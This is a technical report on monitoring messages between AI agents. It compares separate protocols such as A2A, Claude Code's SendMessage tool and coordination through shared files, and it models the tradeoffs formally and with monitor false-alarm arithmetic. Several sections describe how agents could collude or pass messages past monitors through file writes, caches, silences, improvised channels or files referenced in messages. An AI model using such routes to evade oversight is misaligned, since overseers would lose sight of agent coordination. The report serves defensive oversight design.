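# Overseeing messages between AI agents when sending a message is one tool call among many

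## How AI agents act through tools and send one another messages

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing until it finishes its task. The model produces only text, so when it requests an action such as reading a file, running a program or changing a database, other software carries out the request. Many current systems run several agents at once, and the agents have to pass information to one another. Some systems give them a separate channel for messages. In others, an agent sends a message by requesting an action, as it does for everything else, and the log records the message among the agent's other actions.

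### One turn of an agent

Simon Willison, who blogs about language models, defines a tool as a function that the harness makes available to the model. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls, applies permissions and keeps the log. A tool call is a structured request containing a tool's name and its arguments. In Willison's example, the model's opening instructions describe a weather function and how to request it. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes the function's name with the city as its argument. The harness finds this request in the model's output, runs the function and returns the result. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* likewise describes the model as emitting requests and never running anything.

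Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation of a software kit for building agents, describes a harness that first validates the model's request against the tool's schema, the formal description of the input the tool accepts. The harness then looks the tool up in a registry, runs it and formats the outcome as a "tool result" message. If the tool fails, the harness returns the error to the model as a tool result, so that the model can try something else. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lets developers using its own kit attach "hooks", pieces of code that can intercept, modify or block a tool call before it runs.

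The result then enters the model's context, which is the text the model processes to write its next output. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents a command-line coding agent, explains that each pass through the loop is one call to the model, and that each call includes the whole conversation so far, with all earlier tool calls and their results. Long tasks can outgrow the context, so Strands Agents' kit manages the history to keep the most relevant parts within the limit. The loop ends when the model writes a response that contains no tool call. Anthropic estimates that a quick question takes two or three turns, while a larger job, such as restructuring a module and updating its tests, can take dozens of tool calls.

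One agent can therefore reach another only if software places the first model's output, or some trace of it, in the second model's context. There are three common ways to do this, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose two coding agents are working on the same project. One is running a database migration, a change to the structure of the stored data, which adds a column to a table. The other is writing code that needs the new column, so it has to wait and must somehow find out when the migration has finished.

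### The separate channel

In the first arrangement, messages travel over a route that exists only for communication between agents and stands apart from the tools they use for their work. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is an open standard for such a route. As Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, describes it, an exchange has two sides: a client, which wants something done, and a remote agent, which does it. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, reduces the standard to four objects:

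- an Agent Card, a public file that describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate
- a Message, made up of text, files or structured data
- a Task, a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history
- an Artifact, the thing that the task produced.

Suppose the agent writing the code is the client and the agent doing the migration is the remote agent. The client fetches the Agent Card, sees that the other agent offers migrations, authenticates and sends a message to request the new column. The remote agent opens a task, whose state moves from "submitted" to "working" to "completed", and returns an artifact, perhaps a short note with the column's name. The client can check the state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or register a web address to which the remote agent posts them. A notice posted to that address may contain only a task identifier,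 a conversation identifier and the word "completed". Ghumare notes that by default the client's request does not return until the task has ended or paused for input, which suits a five-second answer but causes trouble with a twenty-minute job.

By design, the client sees none of the remote agent's tools, memory or plans. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) argues that the client needs only a stable contract for assigning work and following the result, because the remote agent may belong to another company and draw on private information.

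A simpler version of the same arrangement uses an orchestrator, a program that starts the agents and routes all text between them. The migration agent's closing report goes to the orchestrator, which puts it into the second agent's input. Developers can also combine the two versions. Microsoft (2026) lets them place remote A2A agents beside local ones in workflows where agents work in sequence or concurrently, hand tasks over, or share a group chat.

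A2A is still developing. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, that June. IBM's competing protocol merged into it two months later. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026. According to Rijo, the stable version in November 2026 was 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was a release candidate. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the project moved in August 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 since December 2025. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) counts over 150 organisations behind the standard and reports native support in the cloud platforms of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) gives examples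 of use, including Huawei's phone assistant, which passes tasks to agents inside other apps over A2A. These are the promoters' own accounts, and the number of backers is weak evidence of how many agents exchange messages this way.

The same foundation hosts the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which connects an agent to its tools and data. MCP is meant for links between agents and tools, and A2A for links between agents, but the two roles can overlap. Jones and Blount note that a developer could present a simple A2A skill as an MCP tool. The remote agent would then appear in the client agent's list of tools, next to the weather function. The client agent's model would reach it by writing a tool call, as it would for any other tool, although the channel would still be separate on the network.

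### The send-message tool

In the second arrangement, an agent sends a message by calling a tool whose stated purpose is to deliver text to another agent. It calls this tool the same way it calls the ones for reading files or running commands.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way. According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, the model has one tool, ListAgents, to find out which agents it can reach, and another, SendMessage, to send text to one of them by name. A2A has an unrelated operation that is also called SendMessage. In the documentation's example, one agent tells another that the schema migration has finished, that the new column is "tenant_id", and that it is now safe to build on the main branch of the code. The model can send such a message without a request from the user, and the receiving side has settings to accept, hold or refuse it.

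If the receiving agent is busy, its model reads the message between two tool calls, so the message never interrupts a running tool. If the agent is idle, the harness starts a new turn with the message as its input. The agent receives only the message text, without the sender's conversation history or files. The text travels over a local connection when both sessions are on the same machine, and goes through Anthropic's servers only when they are on different machines.

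The second agent can also use SendMessage to ask for a single notice the next time the first agent goes idle. The harness sends this notice, sometimes with a one-line status, so the first agent does not have to write anything.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which a lead agent starts several teammates that write to one another with the same tool. Each agent's mailbox is an ordinary file on disk. To send a message, the harness adds an entry to the recipient's file, and it reports the message as sent only if that write succeeds. At the operating system level, the message is a change to a file, and only the tool's name and the harness's handling of the entry distinguish it from other file changes.

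### Shared effects

The third arrangement needs no messaging feature. Information rides on any tool whose effects a second agent can see.

In Claude Code's teams, teammates with the right tools share a task list, which lets them coordinate without sending messages. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and an agent cannot claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. For example, when one agent marks a migration as completed, the harness unblocks the task of writing the code, and a second agent picks it up without either agent having written to the other. Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes fail to mark finished work as completed, which leaves the agents that depend on it waiting.

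The same fact can reach the second agent in many other ways. The first agent might add a line to a shared notes file, or create a file whose name indicates that the migration is over. It might also do nothing further, and the second agent might query the database and find the new column. The file name, the task status and the column are all carriers, meaning the ordinary text, choice or action that conveys the message.

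A task list, the separate channel and the send-message tool are all sanctioned channels, because the operator provided them so that agents could coordinate. An improvised channel is one that agents make from something provided for another purpose. In 2026, for example, agents turned a package server and a wiki into message boards.

### The record each arrangement leaves

The operator who wants to know later how the second agent learned about the migration will find different things in each case.

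| Arrangement | On the sending side | On the receiving side | Does the record name a recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channel | A task with an identifier, a history and the state "completed" | The new state and the artifact, under the same identifier | Yes |
| Send-message tool | A SendMessage call with the text | The text, with the sender's name and usually a reply address | Yes |
| Shared effects | A task update, a file write or a database command | The result of the second agent's own later look at the list, file or database | Usually not |

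The separate channel keeps only the exchange, with both sides under one identifier. If the remote agent belongs to another company, the client can't see what it did between the "working" and "completed" states. A remote agent may also answer a small request with a direct message instead of opening a task, which leaves no task history to consult.

When an agent uses the send-message tool, the text of the message appears in the transcript. The user of the receiving session sees a one-line preview with the sender's name and can open the full text. Claude Code removes the team's directory, including the mailbox files, at the end of a session, so someone who investigates a week later has to work from the transcripts, if the user's retention settings have kept them that long.

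Agents that communicate through shared effects leave plenty of evidence, but it looks like ordinary work. The first agent's log contains a file write and the second agent's log contains a file read, but neither log records that the write was meant for the second agent. To reconstruct the message, an investigator has to compare the two logs and work out that the read followed the write and changed what the second agent did next.

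### Oversight, collusion and hidden messages

This matters little when the agents are coordinating a migration that everybody wants, but it matters more when they might do something their operators would object to. The rest of this report uses four terms from the literature on that problem.

A monitor is a person, program or model that examines what agents do in order to flag or stop misconduct. It can check a tool call after the harness receives it but before the harness runs it, or it can review the logs afterwards.

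Collusion is cooperation between agents toward an end that their operators did not intend and that harms the operators or others. For example, two agents collude if they agree to report the migration as tested when neither has tested it. Collusion does not require secret messages, since the agents can agree to this in plain language over an approved channel.

Steganography means hiding a message inside content that looks innocent, so that no one notices it. A standard example is a note about the weather whose first letters spell out a second message. Encryption, by contrast, hides a message's meaning but not its existence.

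A covert channel carries information through a mechanism not designed for it. For example, if a program can tell from delays in its own work that another program is busy, those delays can carry information. Covert channels differ from steganography, which hides a message inside other content, and either can occur without the other. If an agent leaves a plainly worded note in a place meant for something else, a monitor that reads only the sanctioned channels will miss it.

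Operators who let agents communicate through tools need to know what a monitor can still see when a message is one tool call among many, and what it is likely to miss. Developers must also decide whether to build a separate channel where people can inspect agents' messages. Such a channel would put the messages in one place, provided that agents don't also send them through the files, task lists and databases they share.

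## When an action counts as a message

A monitor for messages between agents must tell which tool calls are messages. It can identify a SendMessage call by the tool's name. A file write or database command is harder to classify because it may inform another agent, carry out the sender's own task, or both. A usable definition starts with one agent's influence on what another observes, then adds one condition about the receiver and one about the sender.

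### Influence, cues and messages

Suppose that agent A could take action a or some alternative a′, and let o_B stand for what agent B observes, now or later. A's choice influences B if

P(o_B | do(a)) ≠ P(o_B | do(a′)),

which means that changing A's action changes how likely B is to observe one thing rather than another. The word "do" means that someone sets A's action from outside and leaves the rest of the world alone. This rules out mere correlation. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, describe agents that decide in advance to meet at one place if the sun shines and at another if it doesn't. Each agent's route then predicts the other's, but sending one of them the wrong way would not change the weather that the other sees.

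In the migration example, adding the column influences the second agent because a query on the table now returns a different result. A calculation that the first agent does in its own context, leaving no trace elsewhere, doesn't influence the second agent.

Influence becomes a cue when B would have acted differently if it had observed something else. For example, the column is a cue if B starts writing code because it found the column. If B lists the table's columns for an unrelated reason and carries on as before, there is influence but no cue.

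An action counts as a message when one agent takes it so that another will draw on it. Only the first agent's purpose matters, so a note it leaves for the second agent is a message even if the second agent ignores it. A column that the first agent added only because the user asked for it can be a cue, but it is not a message.

Some philosophers require more than this. Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, cite Paul Grice's example of a door slammed in someone's face. On Grice's account, the slam communicates anger only if the other person realises that the slammer meant to do it and meant him to see that. This requirement suits conversation, but a monitor that applied it would miss some messages between agents. For example, an agent might plant a file so that a second agent acts on it, and conceal where the file came from. The second agent would not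 recognise any intention behind the file, but a monitor should still treat it as a message.

### What a log can show

A log is good evidence that one agent influenced another when the mechanism is simple, as when it shows that A wrote text to a file and B later read the same text from it. It is weaker evidence when A may have influenced B through a delay or the load on a machine, since many other things affect those too. An investigator may then have to rebuild the environment and rerun it with A's action changed.

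To establish a cue, the investigator has to find out what B would have done if it had read something different. This is easier with software agents than with people. Because a model's context is text, the investigator can restore B's context up to the moment of the read, replace the tool result, and let the model continue. The same model can give different outputs from the same context, so the investigator needs to compare many runs with the original result against many with the replacement. B's transcript may also contain a stated reason, such as "the column exists, so I can start". That is easier to obtain, but a model can leave out or misstate what influenced its action.

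Logs don't record why A took an action, so overseers have to infer its purpose from A's instructions, its chain of thought (the text a model writes while reasoning, before it acts or answers), any earlier agreement with B, and the pattern of A's behaviour. One useful test is to run A where B cannot see the result and check whether A still takes the action. If A writes a status file only when B has access to the folder, it is probably writing for B.

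### Speech acts as planned actions

The idea that communication is a kind of action is much older than language models. Philosophers use the term "speech act" for what a speaker does by saying something, such as requesting, warning or promising. Cohen and Perrault put speech acts into a planning system, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Such a program represents each action by its effects and the preconditions that must hold before it can take place.

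Their MOVE action, for example, has the precondition that the agent is at the starting point and the effect that the agent is at the destination. INFORM has the same form. Its precondition is that the speaker believes a proposition, and its effect is that the hearer believes that the speaker believes it. For REQUEST, the speaker must believe that the hearer can do the requested action and that the hearer believes this too. The effect is that the hearer believes the speaker wants it done. For every action, the agent must also want to perform it.

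In the paper's main example, the system wants John to be outside the room. A MOVE by John would achieve this, but he has to want to move. The planner works backwards from that condition and finds that John will want to move once he believes the system wants him to, and that a REQUEST would give him this belief. The statement "I want you to leave" is an INFORM about a want, but it could replace the REQUEST in the plan because it gives John the same belief. The planner selects both speech and physical actions by their effects.

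Cohen and Perrault also argue that some supposed rules of language are really rules of sensible action. The philosopher John Searle held that a request is out of place if the hearer is obviously going to do it anyway. The planning system needs no special rule for this. If its stored beliefs include that John already wants to leave, that condition for his leaving is met, and the system doesn't plan a request to make him want to.

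The theory is a simplification, as its inventors acknowledge. In it, John wants to move as soon as he knows that the system wants him to, which they say trivialises the process of getting someone to want something. They also postpone the condition that a speaker must intend the hearer to recognise the act. Even so, the theory clearly distinguishes MOVE, which changes where someone is, from INFORM, which changes what the hearer believes about the speaker. A monitor that sees only tool calls cannot observe that difference directly.

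### Languages with a separate message layer

In the 1990s, designers of agent systems adopted the idea of speech acts but put them in a separate layer. Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994) presented the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language in *KQML as an agent communication language*. A KQML message wraps its content in an envelope. The envelope opens with a "performative", a word that identifies the speech act, and usually also gives the receiver, the language of the content and the vocabulary the content assumes.

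*The KQML Language* gives an example query about the price of IBM shares. The performative is "ask-one", the receiver is "stock-server", and the content is a short expression with a blank where the price should go. Changing the performative to "ask-all" requests every answer at once, and "subscribe" can request all future changes. The software that handles these messages ignores the content, except to find where it begins and ends, and can route a message using the envelope alone.

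FIPA (2002), the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a non-profit association in Geneva, went further and standardised the meaning of 22 such acts. Its definition of "agree" is typical. Agent i tells agent j that it intends to do something once a certain condition holds. If α stands for the statement that i has this intention, the definition reads:

- Feasibility precondition: B_i α ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j α ∨ Uif_j α)
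- Rational effect: B_j α

In words, i believes α and does not believe that j already has a firm or tentative view on α. The aim is for j to believe α, but an act can fail to achieve its aim. In the entry for "cancel", FIPA notes that the receiving agent is free to ignore even a request to stop.

Every message in such a layer carries a label, so a monitor can collect all the requests or all the agreements without interpreting any prose. It cannot check whether the sender chose the label honestly, because FIPA defines the acts by beliefs and intentions. A message marked "agree" looks the same whether or not the sender means to do the work. The label may also be the only thing a monitor can count on. FIPA's specification of message structure requires only the label, which it calls the performative, although most messages are expected to name a sender and a receiver as well.

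The layer also covers only the messages that agents send through it. An agent that replies to a request by changing a shared database produces no performative. Claude Code's SendMessage tool has the same limit, and it doesn't label messages with performatives.

### Agents in a shared world

Decision theory offers a precise version of the claim that messages are actions. The standard model for agents that work together with incomplete information is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, define it, the model consists of:

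- I, a set of n agents
- S, the states that the world can be in, including a starting state
- A_i, the actions available to agent i
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents together take the joint action a
- Ω_i, the observations that agent i can receive
- O(o | a, s′), the probability that the agents together receive the joint observation o after joint action a has led to state s′
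- R, a reward that all the agents share
- T, the number of steps.

At each step all the agents act, the state changes, and each agent receives its own observation. An agent's policy maps everything it has observed so far to its next action. Solving the problem means finding the set of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected total reward. In a common example, two robots on a grid have to meet as soon as possible. Each knows its own position but not the other's, and a robot that tries to move sometimes stays where it is.

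The model has no messages, but one agent's action can still influence another. Suppose that the world is in state s, A does a and B does b. The probability that B then observes o_B is the sum, over every state s′ that could follow, of the probability of reaching s′ times the probability that B observes o_B there. If this sum changes when A does something else, A's action influences B. In one of Goldman and Zilberstein's examples, robots carry flashlights, and one robot can change what the other sees by switching its light on.

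Robots can communicate through the effects of their actions. Goldman and Zilberstein call this indirect communication, and illustrate it with two robots that settle on a rule before they start, as part of their policies. If robot 1 sees robot 2 at a particular location, they will meet at one place, and otherwise at another. Robot 1 then uses robot 2's position to decide where to go. Someone with only a record of their positions would see robot 2 standing somewhere and robot 1 moving, with nothing to connect the two.

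The model also makes purpose testable. A Dec-POMDP policy contains no intentions, only actions that lead to more or less reward, but some actions are worth taking only because another agent will see them. If the best policy has robot 2 make a detour to the agreed location, and the detour would waste time if robot 1 were blind, then the detour serves to inform robot 1. Running an agent where its partner cannot see the result is the same test.

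### Folding messages into actions

A second version of the model, the Dec-POMDP-Com, adds a set of messages, Σ, and a cost for sending each one. At each step, every agent acts, observes and then sends a message, which arrives immediately. Each agent therefore has one policy for acting and another for communicating. Σ includes a zero-cost "null message", which an agent sends when it has nothing to transmit.

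Seuken and Zilberstein prove that the two versions are equivalent. Turning a Dec-POMDP into a Dec-POMDP-Com is trivial, since the set of messages can be empty. To go the other way, they build a Dec-POMDP in which messages are ordinary actions and observations:

1. Each state gets a marker, 0 or 1, so the new set of states is S × {0, 1}. With the marker at 0 the agents can only take their ordinary actions, and with the marker at 1 they can only send messages.
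2. The messages join each agent's set of actions, which becomes A_i ∪ Σ.
3. Each combination of messages that an agent could receive from the n − 1 others becomes a possible observation, so the set of observations becomes Ω_i ∪ Σⁿ⁻¹.
4. An ordinary action changes the world as before and sets the marker to 1. Sending messages leaves the world as it was, sets the marker back to 0, and shows each agent the others' messages with probability 1.
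5. The cost of the messages goes into the reward.

An agent in the new model has the same information at each point as in the old one, so the best policies carry over. The number of possible observations grows exponentially with the number of agents, but Seuken and Zilberstein show that the growth is small enough for their result to hold. This growth doesn't arise with two agents, because each agent receives only one message at a time.

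Their formal definition of equivalence is weaker than the word suggests. Two models are equivalent if their decision problems are complete for the same complexity class, meaning they are among the hardest problems in that class. Both versions of the Dec-POMDP are complete for NEXP, a class of problems so hard that exact solutions are rarely practical. By that definition alone, a Dec-POMDP would also be equivalent to certain tiling puzzles that involve no agents. The five-step construction is more informative because it shows that a dedicated channel adds nothing to what agents can express, provided that the world contains suitable actions and observations.

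The construction adds those actions and observations itself, so it doesn't show that every environment already has them. Goldman and Zilberstein define a class of problems in which one agent's actions affect neither the other agent's part of the world nor its observations. In those problems, A's actions can't inform B, and the agents can learn the full state only through direct messages, unless they share some outside signal such as the weather. This would be true of two software agents in fully sealed environments, but not of two agents with write access to the same project.

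The equivalence also doesn't establish how easily a third party could oversee the agents. The model contains no monitor and no measure of how hard the agents' behaviour is to interpret. All the agents share one reward, so there is no operator whose interests could differ from theirs. The complexity results, including Goldman and Zilberstein's finding that neither direct nor indirect communication changes the worst-case complexity, concern how hard it is to compute the best policies, not how hard it is to oversee the agents.

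Anyone with the log could easily pick out the messages in this construction, because each one keeps its own symbol, occurs only in its own phase and arrives unaltered. The construction resembles a send-message tool much more than a file name whose meaning two agents have agreed on. Seuken and Zilberstein recommend choosing between the versions by purpose. The one without messages is more compact, and the one with messages is better for studying the effects of communication, which is closer to what a monitor does.

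### Traces in a shared environment

In biology, stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term in 1959 to explain how termites build a nest without a leader. One termite drops a pellet of soil, the pile prompts others to add to it, and a pillar forms without any termite directing another. Ants do something similar when they follow a scent trail and strengthen it as they go.

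Agents that work from a shared task list or codebase coordinate in the same way. In Dec-POMDP terms, one agent's action changes the state, and another agent's later observation depends on that state. Stigmergy requires influence and cues but not messages, because the agent that leaves a trace may not intend it for any reader.

Traces are hard to follow in a log because they last and accumulate. The agent that left one may have stopped running long before another finds it. If ten agents have edited a file of notes and an eleventh acts on its contents, the log will show ten writes and a read, but the eleventh may have responded to something that no single write contained.

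### Four hard cases

A commit is a saved set of changes to shared code, with a short description attached. The description is a message, since it exists for others to read. The code is harder to classify, because an agent writes it to make a program work but may also choose a function name so that the next agent knows how to use the function. Goldman and Zilberstein note that an action can gather information, change the environment or communicate indirectly, and a commit may do the last two at once. So it makes more sense to ask what each feature of a commit is for than to ask about the commit as a whole. Features that the task did not require are the most likely to be there for a reader.

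An agent on a long task may keep notes to itself in a file because its context cannot hold everything. If a second agent finds the file and uses it, the notes are a cue but not a message. They become messages if the first agent learns that it has a reader and starts to write for that reader. It is also unclear whether an agent that restarts with an empty context is still the same agent, since it knows its earlier work only from the notes, much as a stranger would. If each run counts as a separate agent, notes left for a later run are messages too. Operators need to settle this before they count messages, and the same question arises for the notes found on OpenAI's package server.

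A shared cache keeps copies of files that agents have downloaded, to speed up later requests. If agent A downloads a library, agent B may be able to see the copy and might conclude that A has started on a particular part of the project. The download is then a cue. If A downloads a library it doesn't need so that B will see it, the download is a message. The log entry is the same in both cases, and the best available evidence for telling them apart is whether A went on to use the library. One download conveys very little, but a long series could convey more, depending on the channel's capacity (the most information it can reliably carry).

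A deliberate silence leaves no entry in a log of tool calls. Suppose the first agent has promised to report any failure of the migration by noon. If noon passes without a report, the second agent can conclude that the migration has not failed. The silence meets the test of influence because a report would have changed what the second agent observed. The Dec-POMDP-Com covers this case by including the null message in Σ, so saying nothing is one of an agent's choices. To notice a silence in a log, a monitor has to know what the agents expected to hear, which in this case means knowing about the promise.

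### Judging by purpose or by effect

An operator could write an oversight rule that covers an action only if the agent meant to inform another agent. This fits the ordinary meaning of "message" and exempts most work, so the migration agent would not have to explain every column it adds. The rule is also close to what operators worry about, since collusion is cooperation toward a goal.

A rule based on purpose requires someone to establish the purpose, but no one outside an agent can inspect its beliefs and intentions. FIPA's definitions depend on both, so they have the same weakness. Such a rule also misses harm that nobody planned. For example, the second agent may pick up a password from notes the first agent wrote for its own use. Training that rewards two agents for joint success could also give one of them habits that inform the other, without any sign of a purpose in what it writes.

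A rule based on effect would count any action as a message if it changes what another agent can observe, such as saving a password in shared notes or a download in a shared cache. An operator can apply much of this rule without guessing why an agent acted, because file permissions and network access already show which agents could affect one another.

A rule that counts an action as a message whenever it affects what other agents can observe would cover almost every useful action among agents that share a codebase. If a monitor flagged all of these actions, its reviewers would have too many to check, and if an operator blocked them, the agents couldn't work together. Narrowing the rule to cues, the effects that another agent draws on, would help, but confirming a cue requires running the model repeatedly, which takes too much compute to do for every file read.

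Effect is the better basis for deciding what to record and which agents should share an environment, since an unnecessary log entry does little harm and a missing one may be impossible to recover. Purpose is better for judging whether agents have done something wrong, because a mistaken judgment can halt legitimate work. For the two agents on the migration, the operator would log every read and write of the shared table and files, and would look into purpose only when one agent acted on something the other had no need to leave there.

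## What a monitor gains and loses when messages are calls to a send-message tool

A send-message tool makes it much easier for a monitor to tell which actions are messages, since nearly every call to the tool is one. How the harness handles the call determines what else the monitor can learn and whether it can act in time. Anthropic documents Claude Code's SendMessage tool in enough detail to trace a message from the sending agent to the receiving agent.

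### The path of one message

Anthropic revises the tool often, so this example uses version 2.1.251, the newest named on Anthropic's page about messages between sessions on 22 September 2026. Suppose the migration agent wants to tell a second session, "api-worker", that the new column is ready.

The model starts by calling ListAgents. Sessions register themselves in files on the machine's disk, and Claude Code reads these files to find other sessions on the machine. Two sessions can reach each other only if they have access to the same files, so a session inside a container (an isolated environment with its own filesystem) can't message one outside it. If two sessions share a name, the model uses a short identifier as the address instead.

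The model then calls SendMessage with the recipient and the text. Claude Code refuses to send a text of more than about a million characters, a message to the sender's own session, or further messages after a rapid burst has filled the recipient's inbox. It also refuses if the inbox fails a safety check, for example because the process behind it isn't the expected one. None of these checks depends on what the text means. The user can also require their own approval before each message goes to another machine, even in the mode that skips ordinary permission prompts. This requirement doesn't apply to messages that stay on the same machine.

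When the message arrives, the receiving session's setting determines what happens to it. "Accept" delivers it, "hold" sets it aside and shows the user a notice, and "refuse" drops it. If nobody has chosen a value, Claude Code compares the permission modes of the two sessions:

- If the receiving session still uses permission prompts, Claude Code delivers the message, unless the sending session reports that it skips them.
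- If the receiving session skips permission prompts, Claude Code holds the message, unless the sending session reports that it skips them too.

When Claude Code holds a message under this default, it opens a dialog with the sender's name and a preview, and drops the message if the user doesn't answer within five minutes. The default protects least when two sessions both skip prompts, because they exchange messages, and can act on them, without anyone's approval.

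Claude Code delivers an accepted message to api-worker between tool calls, adds the sender's name and tells api-worker's model that the text came from another session, not the user. The message can't grant permission for anything. If acting on it requires a permission api-worker lacks, api-worker's user sees the same prompt as for any other work.

### Enforced rules and instructions

Claude Code's software enforces some of these rules. Others are instructions to the model, which it may fail to follow.

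| Rule | How Claude Code applies it |
|---|---|
| Limits on length and on rapid bursts | The software refuses to send the message |
| The recipient's accept, hold or refuse setting | The software delivers, holds or drops the message |
| No approval by message | The software doesn't accept a message as the answer to a permission prompt |
| No commands by message | The software passes a command in the text on as plain text |
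| No asking another session for an action that the sender's own session has blocked | An instruction to the sending model |
| No changing permission settings or other configuration because another session asked | An instruction to the receiving model |
| Treating the text as another agent's and not the user's | The software adds the label, and the model has to heed it |

An operator can test the software's rules with a few trial messages. But a model may follow an instruction many times and then break it, so a monitor has to keep looking for breaches. One sign would be a session that is denied an action and then messages another session, which soon attempts the same action.

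Claude Code's agent teams have a further check in "auto mode", where a classifier replaces permission prompts. The classifier reviews each message between agents before delivery and can block it. It also treats another agent's claim that the user has approved something as untrusted. The software enforces each block, but the classifier decides what to block and can be wrong. This is how Anthropic described the feature on 24 October 2026, when the newest version named was 2.1.296.

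Even a genuine approval message may not be evidence that anyone reviewed the plan it approves. When a teammate in plan mode finishes its plan, it asks the lead agent for approval, and Claude Code grants the request as soon as it arrives, without a review by the lead. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through permission prompts.

### What the monitor gains

A SendMessage call contains the recipient as well as the text, unlike a file write, and the log can add the sending session and the time. With a simple search, the monitor can then list every message to one recipient, such as api-worker, or every message sent in the hour before something went wrong.

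When a subagent (a helper that a session starts for part of its task) writes a message, the message arrives under the session's name, and only the text identifies the subagent. The sender's name also doesn't prove who wrote the message. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a cryptographic signature on each message so that the recipient can verify the sender and the content, however many queues the message has passed through. Claude Code restricts each inbox to the user's account on the machine, which keeps out other people's sessions but doesn't prove which of the user's sessions wrote a message.

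When recipients are known, operators can also monitor messaging patterns without reading any text. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends that operators track how often agents send messages, the error rate for each pair of agents, and changes in which agents communicate with which. Operators compare these figures with a baseline from normal operation. AWS warns that without a baseline, anomaly detection produces too many false alarms or misses real problems. But if two agents were already misbehaving when the operator recorded the baseline, their misbehaviour will count as normal.

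The tool also lets the monitor act before the recipient reads the message. A second agent may open a shared file moments after the first saves it, but it can't read a SendMessage text until Claude Code delivers it. People can't approve thousands of messages a day, and the receiving agent may have to wait while they decide. So operators will probably keep manual approval for unusual senders and leave the other messages to an automated check like the classifier in auto mode.

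Because SendMessage is a tool, the operator's existing permissions and logs cover it. An administrator can turn messaging off for a whole organisation with a few lines of settings. But a rule that denies SendMessage takes only the tool's name, so it can't allow messages to one session while blocking messages to another. Denying the tool also cuts off messages to subagents and teammates. For finer control, a developer could write a hook that reads the recipient's name before the call runs.

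Each message should also leave two records, one in the sender's transcript and one in the recipient's. Comparing them can expose a message that never arrived or that changed on the way, and it helps if an agent has falsified one of the transcripts. Mismatches can also have innocent causes:

- The receiving session refused the message, or the user didn't answer the dialog in time.
- Claude Code dropped it as an identical repeat, or because 50 accepted messages were already waiting.
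- A script posted the message to the session's inbox, so no model sent it.
- The sender ran a version before 2.1.236, which reported messages in a rapid burst as sent even when the receiving session had dropped them.

If both transcripts are stored on the same machine under the same account, an agent that can alter one may be able to alter the other. An operator who wants two independent records has to copy at least one elsewhere.

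### Few harmful messages among many calls

Messages are usually a small part of what agents do, and few of them are harmful. In an invented example, an operator's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, of which 20,000 are messages and 300,000 write something that another agent might read. Ten calls a day carry a harmful message. The monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

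If N is the number of calls the monitor reads and h the number of harmful ones among them, the share of its flags that are right is

0.9h / (0.9h + 0.01(N − h)).

With h = 10, the results are:

| Calls the monitor reads | Number a day | Harmful calls flagged | Harmless calls flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 20,000 | 9 | about 200 | about 4.3% |
| All writing calls | 300,000 | 9 | about 3,000 | about 0.3% |
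| All calls | 1,000,000 | 9 | about 10,000 | about 0.09% |

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reviewing the flagged messages takes about 17 hours a day and reviewing the flagged writing calls takes about 250 hours. To bring the share of flagged writing calls that are harmful back to 4.3%, the monitor would have to cut its rate of false flags from 1% to about 0.07%, or one harmless call in 1,500. The example also favours the monitor by assuming the same error rates for both, when a harmful file write is probably harder to recognise than a harmful message because it names no reader.

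A monitor can pick out the 20,000 messages by the tool's name and ignore everything else, much as it would with a separate channel, so the send-message tool doesn't cause this loss by itself. The loss arises when harmful messages may travel by other routes. Reading SendMessage calls alone would be enough only under complete mediation, where every message between agents has to pass the check.

Suppose that four of the ten harmful messages are sent as file writes, and the monitor reads only SendMessage calls. It then catches five or six of the ten on average, and about 2.6% of its flags are correct. An operator can't tell from those flags that the monitor never saw the other four messages, and might take a drop in correct flags as a sign that the agents are behaving better.

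A second check on the flagged calls would help. If it also catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about eight harmful and 30 harmless writing calls remain flagged each day, so roughly one flag in five is correct. This assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. Two monitors built on the same model would probably misjudge many of the same calls, so the second would remove fewer false flags.

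### Messages that point to files

Even a monitor that reads every message may miss what the messages convey. Suppose the migration agent writes, "The column is ready. Follow the steps in docs/after-migration.md." The text is harmless, but the steps themselves are in the file.

If a message mentions a file with an @ sign, the mention arrives as written and Anthropic's software does not attach the file. The receiving model can still open the file with its own tools if its permissions allow it, but the contents then enter its context through a separate file read, which may come many calls after the message. Before version 2.1.251, the software did attach the file when the message started a new turn, so an investigator with older logs needs to know which version each session ran.

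A third agent may also edit the file after the migration agent sends the message but before api-worker reads it. Then api-worker follows steps that the migration agent never wrote. An investigator who opens the file a week later may find a third version. Holding the message for approval doesn't solve this either, because the approval dialog shows the sender's name and a preview but not the file.

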